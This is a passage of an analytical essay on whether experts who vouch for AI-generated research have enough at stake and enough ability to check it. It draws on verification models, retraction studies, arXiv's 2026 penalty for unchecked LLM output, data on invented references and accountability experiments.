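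The model assumes that correct results always pass, but a real expert sometimes rejects a correct argument, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. Let *a*, the false-alarm rate, be the probability that she does. The posterior after a passed check is then *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)], which exceeds *p* only if *d* is greater than *a*. Someone who rejects half of everything at random detects half of all errors, but her approval is worthless because she also rejects half of all correct results. A reader can therefore learn little from a detection rate without the false-alarm rate.

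False alarms also weaken her motive to check, because she loses the benefit of endorsing the correct results she rejects. The maximum value of a check to her falls from *pdB* to *pB*(*d* − *a*). In the example, a scientist who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct results gains nothing by checking. If her false-alarm rate were any higher, she would sign without checking.

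Fixing the detection rate is another simplification, because people usually find more errors when they look for longer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who delegate tasks to an AI system and choose how hard to verify its output. Its numerical example combines verification effort *s* and ability *α* in the formula 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*). With one unit of effort, the formula gives two thirds at an ability of 1 but only one sixth at an ability of 0.1.

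Suppose that value is the detection rate, each unit of effort costs 0.2, and the other numbers in the example stay the same. A scientist with an ability of 1 then puts in about 0.7 units and catches 59 per cent of errors. With an ability of 0.1 she puts in no effort, because even the first few minutes aren't worth it to her. No stake changes this if her ability is below 0.125. So the incentive claim still fails for someone with little ability to judge the work, even if she can spend longer on it.

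Paying scientists to check a claim can succeed where a larger penalty fails, because it offsets the cost of checking without making it riskier to sign. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a reward for verification makes more workers verify, although its effects vary with ability. Ability also limits what a subsidy could achieve here. The scientist with a fixed detection rate of 10 per cent would check if a subsidy covered almost all the cost, but her signature would raise the reader's probability only from 0.80 to 0.82.

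The exposure rate of 50 per cent is also high for a difficult proof. If it falls to 10 per cent, *xL* is 0.8, which is less than the benefit of endorsing. The scientist would then gain by signing a result she knew to be wrong, and only conscience would stop her. The incentive claim and the signal claim both fail, and so does the inference about the source, because she would sign regardless of the system's error rate.

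The errors a scientist would miss also tend to have lower exposure rates, since they are usually hard for others to catch too. Only the exposure rate of the errors she can catch affects whether she checks, because checking does nothing about the rest. She may therefore have good reason to look for ordinary slips but little reason to worry about a deep flaw, even though readers would probably value her name most as protection against that.

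A small stake has the same effect as a low exposure rate, because the two enter her decision only as the product *xL*. When the chance of exposure is one half, anyone with a stake below 2 gains by signing a claim she knows is wrong. Finance research gives some support to the idea that people with little reputation behave differently. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) identifies conditions under which fund managers with good reputations invest in private information while those with poor reputations copy others. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also predicts that people with high reputations copy less, partly because their standing protects them if things go badly. A scientist whose fame protects her after a mistake may likewise be freer to disagree with colleagues, but she has less at stake than her fame suggests, and so less reason to check.

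### Can more liability buy better checking?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a much broader model of an economy in which AI output is cheap and verifying it is expensive. The cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the true outcome is known, divided by her stock of experience. A firm using the AI system verifies a task when this cost is below its verification budget, the most it will spend on verifying that task. Greater liability raises the budget, so firms verify more. If nobody pays for unverified failures, budgets fall to the minimum and firms deploy the output anyway.

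This seems to contradict the result that no stake will induce some endorsers to check. But in the model by Catalini and colleagues, a larger budget always increases the share of work that is reliably verified. A firm facing greater liability can hire a better expert, buy tools or build a test, whereas the scientist in the smaller model is limited to her own detection rate. Liability can therefore lead an institution to improve its checking, if it is able to, even when it would only lead an individual to refuse to endorse. However, their model also includes a "structural blind spot", where the truth takes so long to emerge that no budget makes verification feasible.

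Catalini and colleagues describe liability as an information problem, because an expert can profitably take on a risk only if she can verify the output cheaply. They say that a guarantor's willingness to risk reputation and money is "derived strictly from their confidence in their own verification capacity". If so, willingness to sign would be evidence that the signer could check. But in the smaller model, a scientist may also sign because the benefit is large, exposure is unlikely, or she trusts the source. Her confidence in her own ability to verify can also be misplaced.

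Slow feedback also has different effects in the two models. For Catalini and colleagues, it makes verification expensive, because the verifier remains liable for years. But if feedback is so slow that a scientist's mistake comes to light only after she retires, she may lose little by having signed. The first account fits a firm that has promised to pay whenever a failure emerges. Many individual endorsements come with no such promise, so the second account fits them.

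Their model also gives a reason, which they call the missing junior loop, to expect detection rates to fall. Experts gain the experience they need for verification by doing routine work. If AI systems take over that work and no other training replaces it, the stock of experience shrinks and verification becomes harder. This is a prediction of the model, not a measurement, and they add that simulated practice could offset the loss.

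*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) gives a reason why the prior might fall as well. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough expertise and labour for authorship to be "a costly signal of seriousness". AI has made plausible papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to verify. In the example, if *p* drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even the scientist who catches 60 per cent of errors declines to endorse anything, because 29 per cent of the results that passed her check would still be wrong and her limit is 25. An increase in poor results could therefore stop careful scientists from endorsing claims, while those with little to lose continue to endorse them.

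Credit-rating agencies show how the balance can shift over time. Lovén recounts that the companies being rated paid the agencies, yet corporate ratings stayed informative for three decades because the agencies had reputations to protect. This arrangement failed for structured financial products, which were complex enough for issuers to shop among raters. Fees during the boom outweighed concern for reputation, and regulation guaranteed demand for ratings regardless of their accuracy. The agencies still had valuable reputations at stake, but that was not enough once the benefit of endorsing exceeded the expected loss.

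Other recent models avoid the problem by assuming that somebody can detect the error. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an agent that misreports gains *V* if the report is accepted and loses *L* if an audit detects the inconsistency. If honest and false reports are equally hard to prepare, the agent does at least as well by reporting honestly once the probability of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 8, that is only about 11 per cent, so occasional audits are enough. But this agent, like Bruner's speaker, chooses whether to misreport, so the condition does not apply to an endorser who is sincerely mistaken.

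*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) replaces reputation with a bond. Whoever submits a result posts money and loses it if a challenger demonstrates an error. A challenger expects to profit when the probability of an error multiplied by the bond exceeds the cost of checking the result. A larger stake therefore attracts more scrutiny, whereas in Bruner's game it led the listener to investigate less. The protocol's guarantee depends on the explicit assumption that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost. If nobody can, the submitter won't lose the bond, whatever its size.

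### Why later names may add little

Many results carry several endorsements, but a later endorsement may add nothing to the first. In the model, suppose a scientist who catches 60 per cent of errors has checked a result and signed it. A second scientist with the same ability sees her signature and thinks the result 91 per cent likely to be correct. Checking would save him an expected 0.16 but take effort worth 0.20, so he signs without checking, and the probability stays at 91 per cent. If both had checked without seeing each other's verdict, their two signatures would have raised it to 96 per cent.

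Economists call such behaviour herding, and reputation can make it worse. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) used a model to show that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information. Two managers decide in turn, and neither knows whether he is smart or dumb. Smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, while dumb ones observe unrelated noise. The second manager therefore looks smart if he agrees with the first. If both are wrong, they share the blame, because employers can attribute the error to an unpredictable event that misled smart people too.

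Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that herding requires this sharing of blame only in special cases. Suppose an investment is somewhat more likely to succeed than to fail, and the two managers receive independent signals of equal quality. The first gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels out the first, so success is still more likely than failure. He invests too, to look competent, and nobody learns about his bad signal. An expert who doubts a proof that a respected colleague has endorsed is in a similar position.

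An expert may also misreport when there is no colleague to copy. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants only to look well informed. An evaluator later compares her report with the truth. In the simplest example, the expert's signal reveals the truth with probability *t*, her ability, and is otherwise a coin toss. She does not know her own ability. If its expected value is *Et*, she reports truthfully only when the prior lies between (1 − *Et*)/2 and (1 + *Et*)/2. The upper limit is also the probability that her signal is right.

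For instance, suppose 80 per cent of results are correct and the expert's private judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. If she thinks she has found an error, there is still a 63 per cent chance that the result is correct, so she does best to call it correct without mentioning her doubt. Since she would say the same if she had no doubt, the evaluator learns nothing from her opinion. Concern for her reputation has made her less informative, even though the truth always comes out and she has no other reason to mislead.

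This outcome depends on the penalties. The expert in *Reputational cheap talk* looks just as bad when she rejects a correct result as when she approves a wrong one. In the smaller model, declining carries no penalty and approving a wrong result carries a large one, so a scientist facing a 37 per cent risk of error would decline. Real scientists probably face penalties somewhere between these. Quietly refusing to sign carries little risk, but publicly disputing a celebrated result that turns out to be correct is embarrassing. Silence from experts should therefore reassure readers less than it might seem to.

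An earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), concluded that an expert of this kind can credibly send at most two messages, even if she has a scale of confidence to choose from. She can convey the direction of her opinion but not its strength, so a reader might learn little more from "I am certain of this proof" than from "I think this proof is right". The theory behind this has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani), participants reported on an uncertain state while others judged how well informed they were. As predicted, reporters told the truth more often when the state was more uncertain, though some of the behaviour did not fit standard theory.

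Experts in these models report more truthfully when they know how good they are. In their 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if each expert knows her own ability perfectly and signals are independent, the able ones report truthfully whatever the prior. Partial knowledge helps only if it is good enough, and it helps more when experts do not share their errors. Suppose half of all experts are able, and able ones have accurate signals 90 per cent of the time. By their formulas, an expert who contradicts a colleague needs private evidence that she is at least 60 per cent likely to be able if signals are independent, but 67 per cent if all able experts receive the same signal. AI-generated work may leave experts unsure of their own ability, because most have never learned whether their verdicts on such work were right.

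### When everyone uses the same tools

If five scientists each catch 60 per cent of errors, independently and before seeing one another's verdicts, their five signatures raise the probability that the claim is correct from 0.80 to 0.997. If all five rely on the same AI checker and miss exactly the same errors, the probability rises only to 0.91, the same as with one signature. A reader can't tell from the names which case applies.

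Shared tools also reduce the stake. An endorser who missed an error that the standard checker also missed can say that anyone would have missed it, and colleagues may accept this. In the example, a scientist who detects 60 per cent of errors stops checking for herself if shared blame cuts her loss by more than a third. Her signature then adds nothing, although she can detect errors as well as before. The exposure rate may also fall, because critics who use the same checker will miss the same errors.

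Even a scientist who later finds an error in work she endorsed may have a reason to delay admitting it. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev show in a model that managers may delay abandoning a bad project until a shock hits the whole industry, so that their failure blends in with the others. The scientist could similarly keep quiet until a fault in a popular tool forces many people to issue corrections at once.

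Catalini and colleagues reach a related conclusion about using AI to verify AI. This practice makes verification look cheaper, so the share of work that counts as verified stays high. But if the systems that do and check the work fail in the same ways, the quality of the output can decline unnoticed. They model this with a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume is large but do not estimate.

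Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, applies the point to experts who promise to pay if their work proves wrong. He argues that such promises may become less informative as AI improves, even though some failures will always remain, because progress removes errors peculiar to one system faster than errors that systems share. The remaining errors are then increasingly ones that a verifier using the same underlying model cannot detect. He cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that AI judges' scores correlate strongly (0.84 on average) with the judge's similarity to the system being judged.

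The other two ceilings in Bauer's title are the penalties that courts will enforce and the amount that the expert can afford to pay. A scientist's stake has a ceiling of the second kind, because she cannot lose more credibility than she has. In a companion paper, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) gives a condition for the promise to remain informative. The verifier's reliance on the same model, multiplied by the share of errors that are common, must stay below a limit, which is higher when errors are easier to prove. Both are single-author working papers, and Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm and sells a book based on this research. His condition agrees with the simpler model on the main point, that a promise to answer for errors is informative only if somebody can find them.

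## What an exposed error costs the person who signed

On average, a scientist who endorses a wrong result loses *xL*, the exposure rate multiplied by her reputational stake. The model's values were only illustrations, but retractions give a rough idea of the real ones. A journal that retracts a paper publicly tells readers not to rely on it, and researchers can then compare what happens to its authors with what happens to similar scientists. The studies below follow only authors, not the referees or outside experts who vouched for the same papers.

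### Losses on earlier work

Scientists cite a retracted paper less because they stop believing its results, so the drop is little evidence of what they think of its authors. If they also cite the authors' earlier papers less after the retraction, they probably trust the authors less, since the contents of those papers haven't changed.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) measured how a retraction affects citations to an author's earlier papers. They used retractions since 2000 in the Web of Science, a large citation database, and excluded authors with several retractions. This left 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors, who had written 45,039 earlier papers. They compared each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at almost the same rate until the retraction.

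When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to each earlier paper fell by 4.7 per cent in the first two years and by 12.5 per cent after five or more. The average loss of 6.9 per cent is small for any one paper, but each author had about 26 earlier papers. Together, these lost about 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the retracted paper itself, which lost 2.9.

When the authors had reported the error themselves, their earlier papers suffered no significant loss of citations. Citations to the retracted paper were still 86 per cent below those to the comparison papers after five years, against 82 per cent when others had reported the problem. Other scientists abandoned the result in both cases, but seem to have held the error against the authors only when someone else had reported it. Self-reporting was uncommon, accounting for 312 of 1,423 retractions.

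Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors authors report themselves may be more innocent or easier to explain than the rest. An author who concealed a serious mistake might have been penalized even if they had admitted it. Citations are also a narrow measure of reputation, since they leave out jobs, grants and invitations. Still, the losses are much milder than in Blais's model of scientific trust, which assumed that colleagues never cooperate with a known cheat again.

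### Fault, fame and blame within teams

Judging whether an honest endorser has much to lose requires separating mistakes from misconduct. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members with a retraction to control authors without one. Citations to the first group's earlier papers fell by an average of 10 per cent relative to the controls, as if readers had concluded that the work "was mediocre all along". *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* also cites an average penalty of 10 per cent from earlier research, and one of 20 per cent where the retraction was related to misconduct. If both figures are right, authors whose retractions did not involve misconduct lost less than 10 per cent.

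Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists lost a larger share of their citations than less distinguished peers after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. This weakens the idea that a famous endorser has a special reason to avoid error. She may still lose more citations in total, because she has more to begin with.

Fame can even protect a scientist who works in a team. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), by Ginger Zhe Jin and her co-authors on the 2013 study, examined how a retraction affects different members of the same team. The title refers to the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to receive most of the credit for joint work. Eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier papers, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with somebody eminent. This is compatible with the finding that eminent scientists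 suffer more from misconduct. If readers know who committed the fraud, an eminent culprit has more reputation to lose, but if they don't, they may assume that the less established person was responsible.

An eminent scientist who vouches for AI-generated work may get similar protection, since colleagues can blame the system. Being less involved than a co-author may also help her. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), which examined 1,666 retracted articles, concluded that the penalty falls largely on the authors mainly responsible. Both inferences go beyond the data, though. An outside expert whose name is the main reason people believed a result might get more of the blame than a minor co-author.

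Career studies also find that the reason for the retraction matters. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) compared 1,123 co-authors of 293 retracted articles with a control group. The co-authors' later papers received fewer citations relative to their field after a retraction for fraud, though the evidence was weak (*P* < 0.1), and more after a retraction for error (*P* < 0.01). This comparison excluded the many researchers who published nothing after the retraction, so it missed anyone whose career had ended. The co-authors who continued also published less, which reduced their total citations.

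Shahan Ali Memon, Kinga Makovi and Bedoor AlShebli found in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2025) that authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, particularly if they had little experience or the retraction attracted wide attention. Those who continued kept more collaborations and formed more new ones than similar authors without a retraction. An average loss of citations therefore hides very different outcomes. A retraction may end a junior researcher's career but leave an established colleague with most of his standing. But some of those who left may have been about to leave anyway, or may have left because of misconduct rather than the loss of reputation alone.

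### If colleagues forgive honest errors

In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers about scientists whose findings did or did not replicate. Respondents, researchers included, cared more about how a scientist pursued knowledge and responded to the new evidence than about whether the original finding was true. But the scientists they judged were imaginary, and people may be less generous towards a rival whose mistake has wasted a year of their work.

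This leniency is a problem for the argument from reputational stake. Suppose a physicist vouches for a long AI-generated proof after examining it as well as she can, and someone later finds a flaw that no physicist could reasonably have caught. Her colleagues will probably forgive her. If she expects this when she signs, the errors she cannot find pose little risk to her reputation, however great it is.

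Her colleagues might still blame her for vouching at all. If she implied that she had followed the whole proof, the flaw would reveal that she had overstated what she knew. That is a fault in how she pursued knowledge, so the respondents' standard would count against her. How much she loses may depend on whether colleagues think she was an unlucky expert or should have declined to vouch. The retraction studies don't show which view they would take of a person who endorsed someone else's work.

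There is also a good case for leniency, because harsh penalties for honest error would discourage people from admitting it. When an author reports her own mistake, citations to the paper collapse, whereas she probably keeps them if she stays silent. If others later expose the mistake, she also eventually loses about an eighth of the citations to her earlier work, on the estimates by Lu and colleagues. But if the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected loss of those earlier citations is only about 0.6 per cent. On these figures, silence is already in her interest, and penalizing confession would make it more so. Authors who come forward presumably do so partly out of conscience, and forgiveness makes it easier for them.

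Leniency towards exposed errors gives endorsers less reason to check before signing, but it may bring more errors to light afterwards. Formal penalties could upset this balance if they ignore the cause of a retraction. According to Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare any retractions. If assessors count every declaration against the applicant, they will penalise a scientist who corrects an honest mistake, even if her colleagues think better of her.

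### How often errors come to light

Dividing the share of papers that journals retract by the share that are seriously wrong gives a rough exposure rate. Retractions can be counted, but nobody knows how many papers are seriously wrong, so any estimate has to cover a range of assumptions about that number.

Lu and colleagues report that journals retracted about 0.014 per cent of biomedical papers in the first decade of this century. Journals now retract far more. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* counts over 10,000 retractions in 2023, twice as many as in 2020. If about three million papers are published a year, that is about 0.33 per cent. But the publisher Hindawi alone retracted more than 8,000 papers in a purge that began to attract attention that year. Without them, the rate would be about 0.07 per cent.

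The table divides each of these rates by three assumed shares of seriously wrong papers.

| Assumed share of papers that are seriously wrong | Exposure rate at the biomedical retraction rate of the 2000s | At the 2023 rate without Hindawi | At the full 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 7% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Most of these figures are below 10 per cent, whereas the example in the model used 50 per cent. At an exposure rate of 5 per cent, a scientist would expect to lose by signing a result she knew to be wrong only if her stake were more than twenty times the benefit of endorsing it.

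For honest errors, even these figures are probably too high, because journals retract papers for many other reasons. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) matched retraction notices to papers in a collection used to train AI models. Only 27 per cent of the notices cited errors or unreliable results. Other reasons included paper mills, which sell fake research, or manipulated peer review (22 per cent), duplicated or manipulated images (17 per cent), plagiarism (11 per cent), and falsified or fabricated data (7 per cent). A notice could give several reasons. In an older study, *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, accidental errors accounted for about 24 per cent of retractions. Counting only a quarter of retractions as honest errors would reduce the middle figure in the table from 1.4 per cent to about 0.4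 per cent.

However, colleagues can discover an error without a journal retracting the paper. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5 per cent of them. Some complaints about the rest were presumably mistaken, but a well-founded complaint can harm an author's reputation among those who read it, whatever the journal does. Mathematicians can also write a later paper pointing out a gap in an earlier proof, or tell one another about it.

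Informal exposure, such as a failed replication, seems to do less damage, though. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half, and noted that a failure to replicate appears to have a much weaker effect, if any. If the exposure rate includes failed replications, the average loss should therefore be smaller. Many people miss even a formal retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sampled 400 papers at random from nearly 53,000 retracted at least two years earlier, and found that 53 per cent had been cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

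An average across all of science may also be a poor guide to a famous result. Lu and colleagues found that retractions were more frequent in the highest-impact journals, and that retracted papers had been cited more than others before retraction. More people examine such work and have a reason to report its mistakes. Errors in a celebrated AI-generated proof could be exposed at a rate far above any in the table, at least if readers are able to find them. The three preprints that OpenAI withdrew a day after their release had errors that readers could find.

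### arXiv's penalty for not checking

In May 2026 arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a penalty for authors who had evidently not checked what an AI system wrote for them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for everything in it, however the authors produced it.

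The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", according to Dietterich, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). His examples included references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot comments, such as an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. In such a case, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv bans the authors for a year. After that, they can post papers there only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

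According to ETV Bharat (2026), arXiv imposes a ban only after a moderator flags the paper and the section chair confirms the evidence. Authors can appeal. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder procedure to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed submissions only in some cases, typically lifting the restriction after three. He presented the policy as enforcing existing standards. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any it misses.

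Co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to the submission. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and discipline whoever submitted the paper improperly, although arXiv might also suspend that person. Critics thought the rule too harsh for smaller teams. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked what an author should do about a reference in a language he cannot read or on technical material that only a colleague understands. His objection is fair when the question is whether a source supports a claim, but someone who cannot read a paper can usually still check whether it exists.

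Unusually, the ban punishes a failure to check even if the main result is correct. An invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the paper properly, so the author cannot claim the error was too subtle to find.

### The growth of invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, two other preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some genuine references are always hard to match, so they counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched titles from before chatbots became common. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

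An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The share of papers with such a reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit did not establish that AI had produced every fabricated reference, since paper mills and deliberate manipulation could also be responsible.

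Computer scientists have found the same problem at their own conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 affected papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that verified cases at one conference rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

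People who cite nonexistent papers tend to have less reputation to lose. Zhao and colleagues found that on arXiv, last authors whose papers had invented references had 62 per cent fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and about a third had none. The incentive claim predicts this, but the finding isn't strong evidence for it, because inexperienced authors may also use AI more. They are also less likely to notice an unfamiliar title because they know the literature less well. Larger teams had lower rates of invented references, perhaps because more people looked at the list.

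Authors, moderators and journals let most of these errors through, although anyone can find them by searching for the cited title. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got through moderation, which was not designed to audit reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained.

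### Carelessness that leaves a trace

A ban may work fairly well against invented references. Almost any author who looks for them can find them with little effort, and the detection rate is high, so a moderate penalty could be enough to make authors check. But an author may study a false step in a proof for weeks without noticing anything wrong, so its later discovery doesn't prove that she failed to look. arXiv has no comparable ban for such errors. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* similarly criticizes the lack of an equivalent sanction for poor evidence or illogical arguments.

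Even for references, enforcement takes human work. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. An automated flag is therefore far from conclusive, and somebody has to examine each case before arXiv can fairly ban anyone.

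Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could do this for the thousands of affected papers he expected each year. He told Times Higher Education that if arXiv enforced the rule only selectively, the risk of punishment might be too low to make authors verify their references. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, in a field with many rules and few means of enforcing them. A few well-publicized bans might frighten authors who overestimate their chance of being caught, though the effect would fade if they learned how rare bans were.

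Neither Dietterich's announcement nor Sigurðsson's account in July included a count of bans, so the probability of punishment is unknown. The two large audits can't show whether the policy works, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026. Submission counts can't show this either, because authors could check their papers, as the ban intended, while submitting more of them. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026), and to 42,000 that October, when a cap on each author's submissions came in, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A useful test would compare the rate of invented references before and after May 2026, ideally alongside the rate on a server with no such ban.

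A fall in that rate would still be hard to interpret, because authors can remove the evidence of carelessness without reading their papers more carefully. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that some AI research tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with code. He says the remaining problems are subtler, such as real papers cited for claims they do not support. An author who uses such a tool can satisfy arXiv's rule without checking any of the paper's arguments.

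## Experiments on whether a personal stake makes people check

Career data can't easily show whether a stake makes scientists check, because scientists with more reputation to lose also tend to have more experience and better-informed colleagues. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who has something at stake. They have told participants to expect questions about their decisions, paid them far more for correct answers, or put participants' names on their reports, but none of the participants stood to lose a career.

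### Effort and skill

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to justify their judgements to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability weakens biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. It helps mainly with errors that people make through lack of thought and could avoid without special training. It does little for someone who lacks the necessary skill, such as a person who has never learned to combine probabilities.

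Even where effort would help, accountability works best under fairly narrow conditions. People need to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, because once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. They should expect a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their answer. They should not know what that audience already thinks, because if they do, they tend to say what it wants to hear.

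Endorsers often work under worse conditions than these. When a company asks a mathematician to comment on its model's proof, she can guess which answer the company would like. If she has already praised the proof in public, she also has a position to defend. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Scientists can lose standing by annoying colleagues as well as by being wrong, so fear for their reputation does not always lead them to check carefully.

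### Checking an automated aid

The nearest laboratory equivalent to vouching for AI output is working with an automated aid that sometimes fails. In a study Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments were always right.

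On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students using it missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They estimated that its recommendations were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so they did not follow it because they thought it was infallible. Using the aid was sensible overall, since it raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 in 100.

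Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not. Wilkins cites this result in a thesis but found surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with machines. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* also found a benefit from accountability. It gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task and an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among accountable participants.

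By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may feel accountable because they are careful, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking. Making pilots accountable may have had little effect because their jobs had already given them a strong sense of responsibility. If so, one more penalty may not make a scientist who already worries about her reputation check much harder.

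The student experiments support the incentive claim, but under conditions unusually favourable to it. Anyone who looked at the right gauge could see that the aid was wrong, so checking was easy and the detection rate was close to 100 per cent. Someone vouching for a long AI-generated proof has no equivalent for the whole proof. Lean can check the logic once the proof is formalised, but not whether the formal statement matches the original claim. The aids in these experiments also only announced events and gave simple instructions, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

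### A bonus worth a month's income

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of a very large stake when the errors are harder to see. They randomly offered 1,236 students in Nairobi one of two bonuses for a correct answer. The smaller was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal amount for a laboratory experiment. The larger was 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant earned in a month.

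Some students answered Cognitive Reflection Test questions, which have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 shillings but costs 5. Other students had to work out how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive test, given how common the disease was and how often the test erred. In a third problem, students had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The medical and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

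The table, calculated from the published estimates, compares the two bonuses.

| Problem | Extra time with the larger bonus | Correct with the smaller bonus | Change with the larger bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Medical test, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Medical test, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
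| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Students spent 24 per cent longer on a set of estimates, but an irrelevant number influenced them as much as before. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 4 percentage points on either abstract problem.

More effort helps with the ball problem because the wrong answer is easy to test. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and see that they come to 120. Someone who does not know how to allow for the rarity of a disease can reread the medical problem repeatedly without noticing her mistake. Enke and colleagues similarly suggest that solving such problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Among students with the same incentives, those who spent an extra minute on a problem were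 only about one percentage point more likely to solve it.

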